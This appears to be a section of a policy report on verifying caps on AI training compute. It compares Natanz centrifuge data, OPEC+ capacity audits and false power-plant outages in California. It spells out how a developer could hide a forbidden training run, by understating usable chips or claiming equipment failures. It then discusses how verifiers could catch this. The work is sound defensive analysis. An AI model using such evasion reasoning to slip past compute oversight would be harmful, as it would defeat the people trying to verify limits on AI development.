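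### The dispute over the performance figures

In Nuclear Engineering International, Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) used IAEA inspection data to estimate 0.44 SWU per machine a year, a fifth to a quarter of the values most often cited. They considered Natanz's recent performance the best guide to what Fordow could do in the near term.

ISIS replied in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article* that Barzashka and Oelrich's figure was probably too low. Between June and October 2009, production stayed at 2.75 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride a day while the number of machines enriching fell from about 4,920 to 3,936. Output per machine had therefore risen by a quarter, and some of the machines counted were probably broken or not enriching. ISIS thought 1.0–1.5 SWU reasonable for new machines at Fordow. In *Further Comments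 Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow*, Albright and Brannan (2009) added that past output would almost certainly underestimate a new plant's output, because Iran had learned from running the old one. Barzashka and Oelrich (2009) defended their calculation later that month in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*.

Much of the disagreement about output per machine comes from which machines analysts count. At 2.75 kg a day, Natanz would make about 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride a year, containing about 680 kg of uranium. If the product contained 3.5% uranium-235 and the leftover uranium 0.4%, each kilogram of enriched uranium took about 3.6 SWU, so the whole plant delivered roughly 2,470 SWU a year.

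| Machines counted | Number | SWU per machine a year |
|---|---|---|
| All installed at the end of 2009 | 8,700 | 0.28 |
| Running in June 2009 | 4,920 | 0.50 |
| Running in October 2009 | 3,936 | 0.63 |
| The October machines, if a quarter weren't really enriching | 2,952 | 0.84 |

The first figure is useful for judging how well Iran used its investment, and the last for judging what a well-run machine could do. Every figure in the table would be about a third higher if we assumed that the leftover uranium contained only 0.25% uranium-235.

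An efficiency percentage also depends on which capacity is chosen as the baseline. In July 2010, a newspaper quoted Oelrich as saying that the centrifuges worked at 20% efficiency. Albright, Brannan and Stricker (2010), in *What is Iran's competence in operating centrifuges?*, answered that the machines were achieving two to three times that, with an average output of 0.9 SWU. That output is 45% of a 2 SWU capacity and 60% of a 1.5 SWU capacity, so people who agree on the output can disagree about the efficiency. ISIS (2010) also considered 0.9 an underestimate, because it was calculated as if all 3,936 machines were enriching.

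Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, sided with neither estimate and concluded that public data could not give one authoritative figure. Later results favoured ISIS on learning, at least for a while, since its estimate for early 2010 was about twice the FAS figure. But the improvement didn't continue. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that production had increased to about 150 kg a month, but that this required 5,860 machines, a disproportionately large increase in their number. FAS had been right to doubt that the machines would soon perform as advertised.

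### Poor machines, sabotage or restraint

The low output had three plausible explanations. The IR-1 may have been a poor machine run by inexperienced operators. Saboteurs may have damaged the centrifuges, and the 2010 discovery of Stuxnet, a computer worm built to disrupt centrifuges, gave good reason to suspect this. Or Iran may have limited output on purpose, for instance to avoid provoking other countries.

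Poor machines explain both the idle half of the plant and the low output of the centrifuges that were running. Deliberate restraint could explain the idle half, but it doesn't easily explain the low output, because an operator holding back would most naturally switch off whole groups of good machines and run the rest well. It could feed the running machines too little gas on purpose, but that would wear out its equipment for little benefit. The 2011 figures make restraint even less likely, because Iran was running more machines to get the extra output.

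Sabotage is harder to distinguish from poor quality. A centrifuge may break because of a bad bearing or because somebody altered its speed, and even the operator may not know which. The dates of the failures would help, since an attack should cause a burst of failures in machines that share controls, while poor bearings should also cause failures before and after the burst. For an inspector checking a production limit, however, both are genuine inability.

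According to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, the capacity of Japan's Rokkasho enrichment plant fell from 1,050 to 600 tonnes of SWU a year between 2000 and 2003 as the operator stopped three production lines. CNIC's *News Watch 93* (2003) attributes the second stoppage to frequent centrifuge problems, with more than 4,000 machines halted on that line alone. So a plant can lose over two-fifths of its capacity without any suspicion of sabotage or restraint. Rokkasho is an imperfect comparison for Natanz, because its first two lines had run for nine and ten years before they stopped and many of the machines at Natanz were newer.

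### What the inspectors' data could settle

According to FAS's account of the inspections, the IAEA recorded how much uranium hexafluoride entered and left the centrifuges at Natanz, how enriched it was, and how many centrifuges were operating. The uranium figures are stronger evidence than the centrifuge count. If Iran had secretly enriched some of the declared uranium further, the quantities of product and leftover uranium should not have matched to within measurement error. The uranium figures also show how much separative work the plant did in total, which would settle the argument about the leftover uranium.

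The number of operating machines is weaker evidence. An inspector who counts 3,936 spinning centrifuges in October learns little about how many ran in August, or whether all of them were enriching. To resolve that part of the dispute, the inspectors would have needed continuous records for each group of machines and the dates of failures and replacements. Even these records would not have shown why a group of working machines was switched off.

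Inspectors also could not use the data from Natanz to detect a plant that Iran had not declared, because the poor performance of machines there was not evidence about uranium and centrifuges the inspectors had never seen.

### Plutonium can wait but chip-hours can't

The 3.29 rule applies to any total with a known error, including chip-hours. At the earlier example site, with 60 million active chip-hours, a hidden job of 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.6 million chip-hours at an MFU of 50%. To detect it reliably, the verifier would need a standard error below about 1.7 million chip-hours, or 2.8% of the total. At a site ten times larger, the standard error would have to be below 0.28%. A percentage error small enough to detect the job at one data centre may therefore be too large for a country's whole stock of chips.

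The rule assumes that an honest plant's gap averages zero, which won't hold if the verifier assumes the best achievable MFU. The alarm level should therefore start from the gap that honest developers normally show. If a verifier checks many sites and never finds a surplus like Tokai's in 2005, that is a clear sign that its estimate is biased.

The methods of investigation carry over less well to computation, because it is a flow, whereas plutonium is a stock that can be measured long afterwards. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Inspectors who doubted Tokai's records could sample a tank years after the sludge had entered it, and the fuel factory's operator could scrape old plutonium out of its equipment. Each innocent explanation implied that the plutonium was in a particular place, where someone could measure it.

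A developer that says a hall stood idle last March has nothing the verifier can weigh, because an unused chip-hour leaves no residue. A secret job does produce something, such as a trained model, but the developer can move the model on a few storage drives or delete it. Even if the verifier finds the model, the verifier can't tell from its size how much computation went into it. Natanz is an intermediate case. Enrichment is a flow, but it leaves uranium that inspectors can weigh, so the analysts could agree on total production while they argued about how many machines had been running.

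Some explanations for a compute shortfall concern stocks, such as dead chips or chips in sealed crates, which the verifier can still check a year later if the developer keeps them. A chip register that leaves out replacements will drift from the true number, as Tokai's accounts did when they left out radioactive decay. But claims about missing power, slow software or a lack of customers concern what happened during particular hours, so the verifier can test them only against records from that time.

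Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to supplement the accounts. A verifier of a usage cap would depend on equivalent tools from the first day. Tokai's working group needed eight years, but it could still go back and check the tanks. After eight years of dispute over one month's chip-hours, a compute verifier would have no more evidence than what had been saved during that month.

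## Oil quotas and independent capacity audits in OPEC+

Oil quotas limit a flow, as a usage cap does, and the governments that set them have had to deal at the same time with members that cheat and members that can't produce enough. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and allies including Russia form OPEC+, which limits its members' crude oil output to support the price. The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks* put the group's share of world production at about half in May 2025. Some members pump more than their quotas allow, while others can't reach theirs because they have invested too little or because thieves steal the oil.

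### How OPEC+ counts barrels

A member that exceeds its quota has an obvious reason to underreport its production, so OPEC+ judges compliance by secondary sources, which are outside organisations that estimate each country's output. The group's June 2023 statement, reproduced by SHANA, the Iranian oil ministry's news service, confirms this rule. The energy newsletter MEES counts seven such sources. S&P Global (2023) says its Platts survey estimates production by combining information from officials, traders and analysts with data on shipping, satellite observations and oil inventories, so no member controls all of the evidence.

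Members can still dispute the estimates. Russia's target for 2024 depended on the secondary sources' estimate of its output in February 2023. After Russia worked with those sources to update the figures, OPEC raised the target by 121,000 barrels a day, according to MEES. The correction may have been justified, but it shows that a country can influence outside estimates by supplying data.

Disputes also arise over which oil counts toward the quotas. The Astana Times' *UAE Exit Puts OPEC+ and Kazakhstan’s Oil Strategy to Test* (2026) points out that the quotas cover crude oil but not condensate, a light liquid that comes mainly from gas fields, so Kazakhstan's national statistics aren't comparable with OPEC's. According to UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of its production capacity*, Iraq's quota applies to production, including oil used at home. Iraq's oil minister nevertheless argued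 in November 2026 that his country was complying because its exports were within acceptable limits.

The table compares two members that exceeded their quotas with two that fell short, in thousands of barrels a day. Iraq's output figure comes from the secondary sources, Kazakhstan's from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the African figures from the Platts survey. Kazakhstan's quota is for November and December.

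| Member and month | Quota | Output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, October 2026 | 4,431 | 4,491 | +60 (1%) |
| Kazakhstan, October 2026 | 1,628 | 1,760 | +132 (8%) |
| Nigeria, October 2023 | 1,742 | 1,460 | −282 (16%) |
| Angola, October 2023 | 1,455 | 1,150 | −305 (21%) |

### Repaying overproduction

A member that exceeds its quota is supposed to compensate by producing less than its quota later. Between January 2024 and March 2025, members overproduced by a cumulative 4.573 million barrels a day, according to Argus' *Opec+ overproducers issue new compensation plans* (2025). That figure appears to be a sum of monthly averages, which would make the total about 139 million barrels. Nine months later, the compensation schedules in Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026) still added up to 4.57 million barrels a day, so members had either made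 up very little of the excess or overproduced again by almost as much as they had made up.

Kazakhstan owed more than three-quarters of this. Its schedule required it to cut production to 1 million barrels a day in February 2026, from an average of 1.78 million in 2025. Much of its growth in output came from the expansion of the Tengiz field, which a Chevron-led consortium operates. In October 2025, the energy minister said that Kazakhstan could not yet fully meet its schedules, according to OilReview's *OPEC+ посилює компенсаційні скорочення* (2026). So a party can also claim that it is unable to stay below a cap. A compute developer would find that excuse harder to make, because it can switch off chips, whereas cutting oil production can damage a field or break a contract with a foreign driller.

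Kazakhstan's output fell in December 2025 to 1.522 million barrels a day, 47,000 below its quota. OilReview attributes the drop to bad weather and a drone attack on the terminal that exports its oil. The next compensation schedule reduced the cuts Kazakhstan owed for past overproduction by 48,000, to the 3.488 million reported in Interfax's *OPEC publishes new compensation schedules for four overproducing countries* (2026). OPEC+ therefore seems to have credited the drop as if Kazakhstan had chosen to cut.

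That is reasonable for oil, since a barrel left in the ground supports the price regardless of why it was left there. Compensation would work less well under a compute cap, because a developer that has secretly trained a forbidden model can't undo the training by leaving its chips idle the following month.

### Members that could not reach their quotas

Nigeria could have pumped 2.2 million barrels a day in 2022 but averaged 1.3 million, according to S&P Global (2023). S&P Global's *OPEC+ talks with African producers 'down to the wire' heading into meeting* (2023) attributes the shortfall to underinvestment, technical problems at ageing fields and widespread theft by gangs in the Niger Delta. Angola's output peaked at 2 million barrels a day in 2008, and the country had been unable to meet its quota since 2019, according to Oil and Gas Investor.

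An analyst quoted by S&P Global expected countries with problems above ground, such as Nigeria, to raise production more easily than countries such as Angola, whose problems were below ground and required heavy investment in their fields. Better security might restore Nigerian output fairly quickly. The difference between Nigeria and Angola resembles that between chips waiting for electricity and chips that have failed.

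These countries had little reason to hold back, since they were free to sell more oil and needed the money. It was therefore easy to believe, without an elaborate audit, that they were struggling to produce more. A shortfall under a compute cap is not the same evidence of inability.

When some members can't produce their full quotas, the group's total can also hide cheating by others. Argus reported that in November 2023 some members exceeded their targets by a combined 360,000 barrels a day, but members without enough capacity fell short by more than that. Anyone who checked only the total would have concluded that the group was complying.

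### Why members want a high capacity figure

OPEC+ starts from a baseline for each member and subtracts an agreed cut. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* explains why the baseline matters so much when the cut is a percentage:

*quota = baseline × (1 − agreed cut)*

Suppose a country's baseline equals its assessed capacity, and its quota is 10% below that baseline. If auditors put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, its quota is 4.41 million. If they accept the 5.2 million its oil minister has claimed, its quota is 4.68 million. The extra 270,000 barrels a day would be worth almost $8 billion a year at $80 a barrel, if Iraq could produce and export them.

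A country benefits from an inflated baseline even if it can't produce that much oil. If it can pump only 1.2 million barrels a day but has a baseline of 1.5 million, a 20% cut gives it a quota of 1.2 million, so it can claim to have made its share of the cut without reducing production. A high baseline also leaves room for growth, and a low one may discourage the investors who could pay for that growth.

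Countries with growing capacity object to quotas that leave much of it unused. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had long complained about this. In June 2023, OPEC+ raised the UAE's 2024 quota by 200,000 barrels a day and lowered those of Angola, Nigeria and several other countries that were producing less than their quotas allowed, according to S&P Global.

Moving quota from producers that can't use it to ones that will can raise real output even if the total quota falls. By the end of 2023, Angola and Nigeria had lost a combined 587,000 barrels a day of quota, but compared with October output, Angola's new quota was only about 40,000 lower and Nigeria's was slightly higher. The UAE could pump the extra 200,000 it was allowed. The same would happen under a compute cap if the parties took unused allowance from a developer without electricity and gave it to one with chips ready to run.

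### The 2023 review and Angola's exit

The African cuts of June 2023 were provisional. OPEC+ asked three consultancies, IHS, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy, to assess what Angola, Congo and Nigeria could produce in 2024. Angola had planned for 1.28 million barrels a day and would keep that figure if the consultancies confirmed it. Nigeria had planned for 1.578 million, but its provisional quota was 1.38 million, which could rise if the assessment supported a higher figure.

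As MEES (2023) observed, this gave the African producers a reason to maximise output for five months, and the results were mixed. The countries also complained about the procedure. Their delegates didn't know how OPEC+ would combine three estimates that might disagree. The dispute contributed to the postponement of the November meeting, where the group was supposed to settle the quotas.

According to Nigeria's Ministry of Information, the consultancies arrived at figures of 1.11 million barrels a day for Angola, 277,000 for Congo and 1.5 million for Nigeria. OPEC+ adopted them as targets. Nigeria's target was higher than its provisional quota, so the review is hard to dismiss as a pretext for cutting African quotas. But Angola's target was below the 1.15 million barrels a day it was pumping in October.

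A forecast below current output can be correct if fields are declining, as Angola's had been for years. Its government nevertheless rejected the quota and said it would continue to produce 1.18 million barrels a day, Energy Voice reported. That was 70,000 barrels a day above the quota, a difference of about 6% of Angola's output. Three weeks later, the government announced that Angola was leaving OPEC. The oil minister said that staying would have forced the country to cut production and break contracts, according to DW.

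OPEC+ had planned for the consultancies to assess all members by June 2024, in time to set baselines for 2025. The group later moved the deadline to November 2026, according to S&P Global (2025), and in May 2025 told its secretariat to develop a new mechanism.

### Maximum sustainable capacity

Ministers approved that mechanism on 30 November 2025. It measures maximum sustainable capacity (MSC), which OPEC defines as the highest average daily crude output that a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a year, with planned maintenance included. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) reports that the results would serve as baselines from 2027 and that countries could have them updated every year.

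The definition's 90-day limit excludes oil that depends on years of investment, and its full-year requirement excludes a brief surge arranged for the auditors. A compute verifier would need similar limits. Otherwise, a developer could count chips whose grid connection is two years away, or demonstrate high output for one afternoon by running its cooling system beyond what it can sustain. But the Saudi energy minister also said the OPEC+ assessments would consider planned drilling and new projects, so the auditors still have to judge which promises are realistic.

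The American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton audited most OPEC+ members. Because of sanctions, a non-American firm was to assess Russia and Venezuela. Pravda.ru's *OPEC+ Audits* names that firm as Shri Chandra Energy & Data Processing, but a limited search found no stronger source for this.

Argus reports that Iran's capacity for 2027 would be its average output from August to October 2026, as estimated by the secondary sources. DeGolyer and MacNaughton's *OPEC+ keeps output increase on hold, approves new quota system* (2025) says instead that Iran would use domestic figures. Argus's account is more specific, and Argus is itself one of the secondary sources. If Argus is right, Iran's official capacity would be its average output during a war. A verifier that measured a developer's capacity by its recent use would make the same mistake of treating a temporary fault as a permanent loss.

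### What the audits had settled by December 2026

The auditors were due to finish in September 2026. The war on Iran, which began that February, disrupted expansion projects across the region and made future output harder to estimate. Some members had also failed to provide the necessary information, according to Shafaq News' *OPEC+ delays 2027 oil capacity review*. The UAE left OPEC+ in May and has since raised its output to record levels, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*. The increase supports the UAE's earlier claim that its quota was limiting its output, but this evidence came only after it had left the group.

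The review put Iraq's capacity at 4.92 million barrels a day, according to an Iraqi government spokesman cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026). The IEA's separate estimate was close, at 4.87 million. Iraq's own claims vary much more. Its oil minister wrote to OPEC that the country could reach 5.2 million, while UA.News reports a claim of about 6 million. On 30 November, a deputy prime minister said Iraq was seeking a quota of 5.9 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks with Opec to raise oil quota* (2026).

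Iraq's production reports suggest that countries now have a strong incentive to show high capacity. Iraq told OPEC that it had produced 4.888 million barrels a day in October, almost 400,000 more than the secondary sources estimated. That put it 10% over its quota by its own count, compared with 1% by their estimate. Iraq would have little reason to report the higher number if it were trying to look compliant, but it might do so to prove its capacity. One month at that level doesn't show that Iraq could sustain it for a year.

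A gap between official and outside figures does not always reflect strategy either. In November 2023, Nigeria was arguing for a higher quota, and reporting more output would have helped its case. But it reported 1.25 million barrels a day, less than the secondary sources' figure of 1.37 million, according to allAfrica.

Ministers endorsed the assessments on 29 November 2026 as a reference for 2027 baselines but did not turn them into quotas, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* reports. Countries that dispute their results have until the end of March 2027 to discuss them with the consultants, and the group plans to decide on output in June. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) attributes the delay to Iraq's objections. It also reports that Kazakhstan considered its assessment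 too low, which Kazakhstan's energy ministry denied.

OPEC+ kept its targets in the meantime, and delegates expected them to last through the first quarter of 2027. Rystad estimates that the 17 countries with quotas will produce about 32.3 million barrels a day in that quarter, against a combined target of 34.45 million, according to Trend's *Global oil market faces potential 3.8-mb/d surplus in early 2027*. Since the group as a whole can't or won't reach its target, a higher quota would currently matter only to some members.

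The analyst Rory Johnston considers the figure Iraq wants unreasonably high. In *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*, Johnston (2026) urges OPEC+ to hold to realistic estimates and make them more often. But OPEC+ has not published the national results, so outsiders can't check whether the auditors treated Iraq the same as other countries.

### Using one audit for two purposes

If allowances under a compute cap depended on assessed capacity, developers would have the same reason as Iraq to overstate their capacity. They would have a reason to understate it in an audit meant to explain a shortfall. OPEC+ provides no direct evidence of such understatement, because it doesn't require members to explain why they fell short, but false claims of breakdown have caused problems in electricity markets.

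Using the same capacity figure to set a developer's allowance and to check its claims of broken equipment would leave it less to gain from overstating or understating its capacity. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, of which 80,000 can run, and the cap allows it to use 90% of its assessed usable capacity. An accurate audit would let it run 72,000. If it persuades the auditor that 90,000 can run, its allowance rises to 81,000, but it can no longer blame broken equipment when 10,000 of those chips do no work. If it persuades the auditor that only 70,000 can run, it can hide a job on the other 10,000 working chips, but its allowance falls to 63,000.

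In the second case, the developer runs 73,000 chips in total, openly or in secret, compared with 72,000 if it had been honest. It has taken a serious risk for 1,000 extra chips. That would deter a developer that simply wanted more computing power, but not necessarily one that wanted to do forbidden work:

*understating pays if value of a hidden chip-hour > allowance share × value of a permitted chip-hour + expected penalty*

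The restraint weakens as the cap becomes stricter. If the cap allowed developers to use only half of their capacity, hiding 10,000 chips would reduce a developer's allowance by 5,000 chips instead of 9,000. A developer that had no use for its full allowance would lose nothing by hiding them. The verifier would then have to rely on penalties and inspections.

A cap discourages participants from overstating their capacity only if an unexplained shortfall has consequences. In OPEC+, a member that fails to reach its quota breaks no rule and owes no compensation. It risks a lower baseline at the next review, but it may keep the higher one for years. Under a compute cap, if a developer claimed 90,000 usable chips and 10,000 were missing, it would have to show what had happened to them. Until it did, the verifier could treat the missing chips as possible hidden use.

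A combined audit would also have to date each figure. A developer could truthfully say that only 70,000 chips had power last month and that 90,000 will have it next year. If the audit recorded only one figure, the developer could argue for whichever figure suited it. The auditor should therefore record how many chips could run in each past month, how many can run now, and how many more should be able to run by a stated date. The allowance could then rise only when the additional chips passed a test.

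If the verifier sets the allowance before testing capacity, the developer has a reason to get as many chips running as possible. The test result, adjusted for documented failures, then gives the verifier a minimum capacity to use in later disputes. The test could use proof-of-work instead of real training. A developer planning secret work might still hold some chips back, so the verifier would also need to randomly test chips listed as dead.

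Missing information should count against the developer, whether the audit is used to set an allowance or to measure a shortfall. If a developer refuses to provide its records, the verifier could base the allowance on confirmed use, which gives the developer the smallest allowance, and measure the shortfall from installed capacity, which leaves it the most computation to explain.

Even if every audit were accurate, basing allowances on capacity would reward developers for buying chips and building data centres, although the purpose of a compute cap is to limit computing power. The Saudi energy minister praised the OPEC+ mechanism for a similar effect, because it "rewards those who invest" in production. The parties could avoid this incentive by fixing allowances in advance, for instance as equal amounts or as shares of an agreed total. Developers would then gain nothing by overstating their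 capacity, but they could also understate it without losing any of their allowance, so the verifier would have to check claims of inability more strictly.

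## California power plants and disputed outages

The owner of a power plant can profit from faking a breakdown, whereas an oil exporter that wants a higher quota has no reason to pretend its wells are broken. Wholesale electricity prices in California rose sharply in May 2000 and stayed high for about a year, while generating companies reported unusually many outages. State officials suspected that some of the plants could have run. Several investigations into this reached different conclusions because their methods differed so much.

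### How a false outage pays

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity sales in the United States, distinguishes two ways of holding back power. In physical withholding, a supplier doesn't offer its output even though the market price exceeds its full cost of producing a little more. It might, for example, declare a breakdown at a plant that works. In economic withholding, the supplier asks a price so high that nobody buys. California Parties (2003), a legal filing by the state's attorney general, two state agencies and two utilities, quotes both definitions.

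Electricity markets invite this behaviour when supply is tight. Joskow and Kahn (2002), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, explain that nobody could store electricity and that consumers hardly reacted to hourly prices, so one company acting alone could profitably raise the price by producing less. The condition is:

*withholding pays if output still sold × rise in price > output withheld × profit per unit before the rise*

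Suppose a company owns 1,000 MW of plants that cost $60 per megawatt-hour to run, and the market price is $100. Running all of them earns $40,000 an hour. If the company reports that 200 MW has broken down and the price rises to $150, the other 800 MW earns $72,000 an hour.

The result changes if the company has already sold 900 MW at a fixed price. With only 800 MW running, it has to buy the missing 100 MW at $150 to honour its contracts, and is $13,000 an hour worse off than if it had run everything. Whether a false outage is profitable therefore depends on the owner's contracts, which an inspector at the plant can't see.

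When a power plant's owner falsely reports a breakdown, the plant still stops, so its meter reads zero whether or not the owner is lying. Investigators in California were therefore trying to determine whether owners couldn't run their plants or chose not to. Under a compute cap, a developer could understate its capacity in order to secretly run chips it has listed as dead, which a power meter might expose. It could also do so to keep working chips switched off, as a reserve that its rivals don't count and that it could start if the agreement collapsed. This second case resembles California's because a meter can't distinguish working chips that are switched off from broken ones.

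### Telephone calls and three site visits

FERC's staff published their study of outages in December 2000 on 1 February 2001. According to *Energy Markets* (2001), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), the staff telephoned the generating companies about some 60% of the reported outages, visited the headquarters of two companies and inspected plants at three sites, accompanied by consultants who knew how such plants operate.

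In every case, the staff found that the company had done real repairs or maintenance. The plants were typically 30 to 40 years old and had run harder than usual that summer and autumn, so one would expect more breakdowns. Prices that December were also highest when relatively few plants were out of service. This is only weak evidence against withholding, because demand also affects prices, and when supply is tight an owner can raise them by removing very little capacity.

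GAO concluded that the study wasn't thorough enough to clear the companies. Plants often run with physical problems, such as leaks in cooling tubes, and the owner decides when to stop and fix them. An inspector who finds a leak therefore hasn't shown that it forced the plant to close that week. The industry experts GAO consulted thought it practically impossible to establish whether such an outage was legitimate.

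The staff also couldn't compare the outages with those in earlier years because, FERC told GAO, no accurate data existed for them. They hadn't examined the companies' bids either, so they could have missed economic withholding.

FERC replied that it had only reported finding no evidence of withholding, and had not concluded that none occurred. That distinction is valid, but the study also said, in a passage GAO quoted, that the site reviews were consistent with prices being "driven by demand, not the companies' maintenance practices". The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that a spokesman for Duke Energy, one of the generating companies, said the study affirmed the company's operating procedures. A verifier that reports "no evidence of evasion" after a few telephone calls should expect the developer to cite the report as proof that it complied.

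### Capacity that no outage explained

The *Report on Wholesale Electric Generation Investigation* (2002), by the state's utility regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), treated every reported outage as genuine and examined whether the remaining plants had produced all they could. It covered 38 days between November 2000 and May 2001 on which the grid operator cut customers' power. On most of those days, the cuts affected only businesses that had agreed to interruptions in exchange for lower rates, but on seven, other customers also had blackouts.

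The report examined five companies, AES/Williams, Duke, Dynegy, Mirant and Reliant, whose larger plants had a combined capacity of 16,630 MW. For each hour, it calculated:

*unused capacity = total capacity − reported outages − reserves promised to the grid operator − actual output*

It then compared the result with the power customers had lost. On 7 May 2001, for example, Southern California was 151 MW short, while three of the companies had at least 222 MW of capacity there that they had neither used nor reported as broken. The north was harder to supply because the lines from the south were sometimes full.

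The companies objected that some of these plants had been out of service or still starting up. CPUC staff checked their figures against plant inspection reports and published new figures four months later in the *Supplement to the California Public Utilities Commission Staff's Wholesale Generator Investigation Report* (2003).

| Hours the five companies could have prevented | September 2002 | January 2003 |
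|---|---|---|
| Blackouts, south | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Blackouts, north | 15 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| Agreed interruptions, south | 177 of 219 | 161 of 219 |
| Agreed interruptions, north | 131 of 257 | 116 of 257 |

A third of the avoidable blackout hours in the north disappeared once the staff allowed for start-up times and corrected the records. Other errors understated the available capacity. The grid operator's database listed a unit at Huntington Beach as out of service all day on 30 March 2001, but inspectors who visited that day found it available at full load.

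Even the revised figures don't establish withholding, because the CPUC hadn't tried to find out why each plant produced less than it could. The grid operator might not have accepted a bid, or an owner might have feared that nobody would pay. GAO heard from industry sources that several companies had refused to run because California's utilities owed them money. Knowledge Problem's *California PUC Study of 2000-2001 Blackouts Adds Little Substance*, a blog post by an economist, criticises the CPUC for ignoring the risk of nonpayment. A company that refuses to run because of that risk is choosing not to produce, but it isn't creating scarcity to profit from it.

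FERC (2003) reported that its staff found no material withholding on the seven blackout days. The staff made no finding about other days, or about whether the reported outages were legitimate. The two regulators' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because FERC's staff looked for withholding while the other regulator measured idle capacity.

Accepting every outage also distorted the comparison between companies. On average, 35% of the five companies' capacity was out of service during the hours studied, and on 7 December 2000 almost half was. Mirant and AES/Williams used more of their available capacity than the other three, but only because they had reported so much capacity as unavailable. When outages and unused capacity are counted together, AES/Williams failed to supply 46% of its capacity, compared with 38% for Duke and 37% for Dynegy. If a compute verifier subtracts every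 reported fault before measuring a shortfall, a developer can reduce the measured shortfall by reporting more faults. The verifier should therefore publish the shortfall both with and without reported faults subtracted.

### Inferring withholding from output

Joskow and Kahn used public data to examine whether companies had withheld power in the summer of 2000, when prices were nearly 500% higher than in the two previous summers. They first estimated what electricity would have cost in a competitive market, given gas and pollution permit prices, demand, and supply from other states. Actual prices were well above this estimate for most of the summer.

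High prices alone are weak evidence of withholding. Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* notes that even the most expensive generator has to earn more than its running costs on average, or nobody would build it. So Joskow and Kahn added a second test, focusing on June 2000. They looked for plants that produced much less than they could, even though the market price would have covered their running costs. After allowing for normal breakdowns and capacity held in reserve, they still found a substantial gap between potential and actual output. They concluded that the plants were either "suffering from unusual operational problems" or being withheld to raise prices.

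The economists Scott Harvey and William Hogan replied that operating constraints and the limits of the data could explain the gap. Both problems were real. A plant that would be profitable at 3 p.m. may be off because it takes hours to start and the morning price was too low. GAO's August 2001 testimony, *Energy Markets*, mentions that rules also limited how many hours a year certain plants could run. The public data showed only that a plant wasn't running. The CPUC said that before the winter of 2000, nobody published which units were out of service on a given day.

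The CPUC's revision gives some idea of how much such details can matter, although it covers later months and uses a different method. The corrections reduced the number of avoidable hours in every category, but a substantial number remained in each. It seems reasonable to treat the output gap likewise as evidence that profitable capacity stood idle, but not as a reliable measure of how much.

The comparison between companies is stronger evidence of withholding. Joskow and Kahn found no significant sign of it by one supplier, which had apparently sold most of its output in advance and so had little to gain from higher prices. Operating constraints common to old gas plants should have affected that supplier too, so they don't explain why it differed from its competitors. However, this is only one company, and its plants may have been in better condition than the others. Joskow and Kahn also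 did the research for Southern California Edison, a utility that was buying power at these prices.

The inference fails for individual plants. In a July 2001 paper quoted by the CPUC, Joskow and Kahn acknowledge that it is impossible to prove that any particular unit reported as broken could have run. In data centres, a verifier could use their method to detect that a developer has suspiciously many idle chips, or that idle chips are most common where idleness benefits the developer, but not to identify which racks were really broken.

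### Plant logs and the Enron recording

The best evidence about particular outages came from the companies' own records. The California Parties obtained control-room logs, emails and sworn testimony through FERC's refund proceedings. They alleged at least 14 incidents, covering about 30 days, in which one of the five companies told the grid operator a unit was unavailable while internal records showed the unit could run. Eight of these happened during declared emergencies.

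In April 2000, the grid operator believed that a leaking boiler tube had forced a unit at Redondo Beach to shut down. The plant's records indicated that the shutdown was planned, and the filing claims that somebody invented the leak two days later. In August, Williams attributed an outage at Alamitos to pollution limits. According to the control-room log, the unit was shut down at Williams's request, after Williams had already reported the outage.

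These claims come from parties seeking refunds, but their own experts' estimates suggest that false breakdowns were a fairly small part of the alleged withholding. The companies reported breakdowns at their steam plants about 1.75 times as often as comparable plants elsewhere in the country. The experts estimated that these excess breakdowns removed around 260 MW an hour, and that in many hours the companies withheld 1,000 to 2,000 MW without ever claiming it was broken, so an investigator who studied only the breakdowns would have missed most of the alleged withholding.

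The clearest evidence of intent is a recorded telephone call from January 2001, in which someone at Enron, the energy trading company, discussed finding a reason to take a power plant offline. Output data would have shown only that the plant had stopped, and an inspector might have found something to repair, since old plants usually have some defect. The recording resolves the ambiguity because it shows that the decision to stop came before the reason for it, whereas in a real breakdown the fault comes first.

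A recording like this settles the purpose of one outage, but it can't show how much capacity other companies withheld. Enron also wasn't among the five companies that the CPUC studied. Two of Enron's leading traders pleaded guilty to manipulating the California markets, but the plea that the California Parties quote concerns false schedules, not invented breakdowns. A compute verifier can't rely on finding such a recording, though staff might testify to the same order of events. The verifier can at least require the developer to record the reason for each shutdown beforehand, or within minutes of an unexpected failure, so that nobody can supply one later.

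Williams and Reliant settled cases related to withholding power. Williams paid $8 million over AES plants that had been unavailable, forcing the grid operator to buy more expensive power from other AES plants. It did not admit guilt, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). Reliant's case concerned two days in June 2000 when it offered about 1,000 MW less than it normally would have.

FERC's main investigation of the crisis ended in March 2003. Its report, *Price Manipulation in Western Markets*, concluded that economic withholding had affected prices but left physical withholding to a separate inquiry. FERC ordered that inquiry because it saw a significant possibility that physical withholding had occurred, according to *Staff's Initial Report on Physical Withholding by Generators* (2003). The order came more than two years after FERC staff had visited the three sites.

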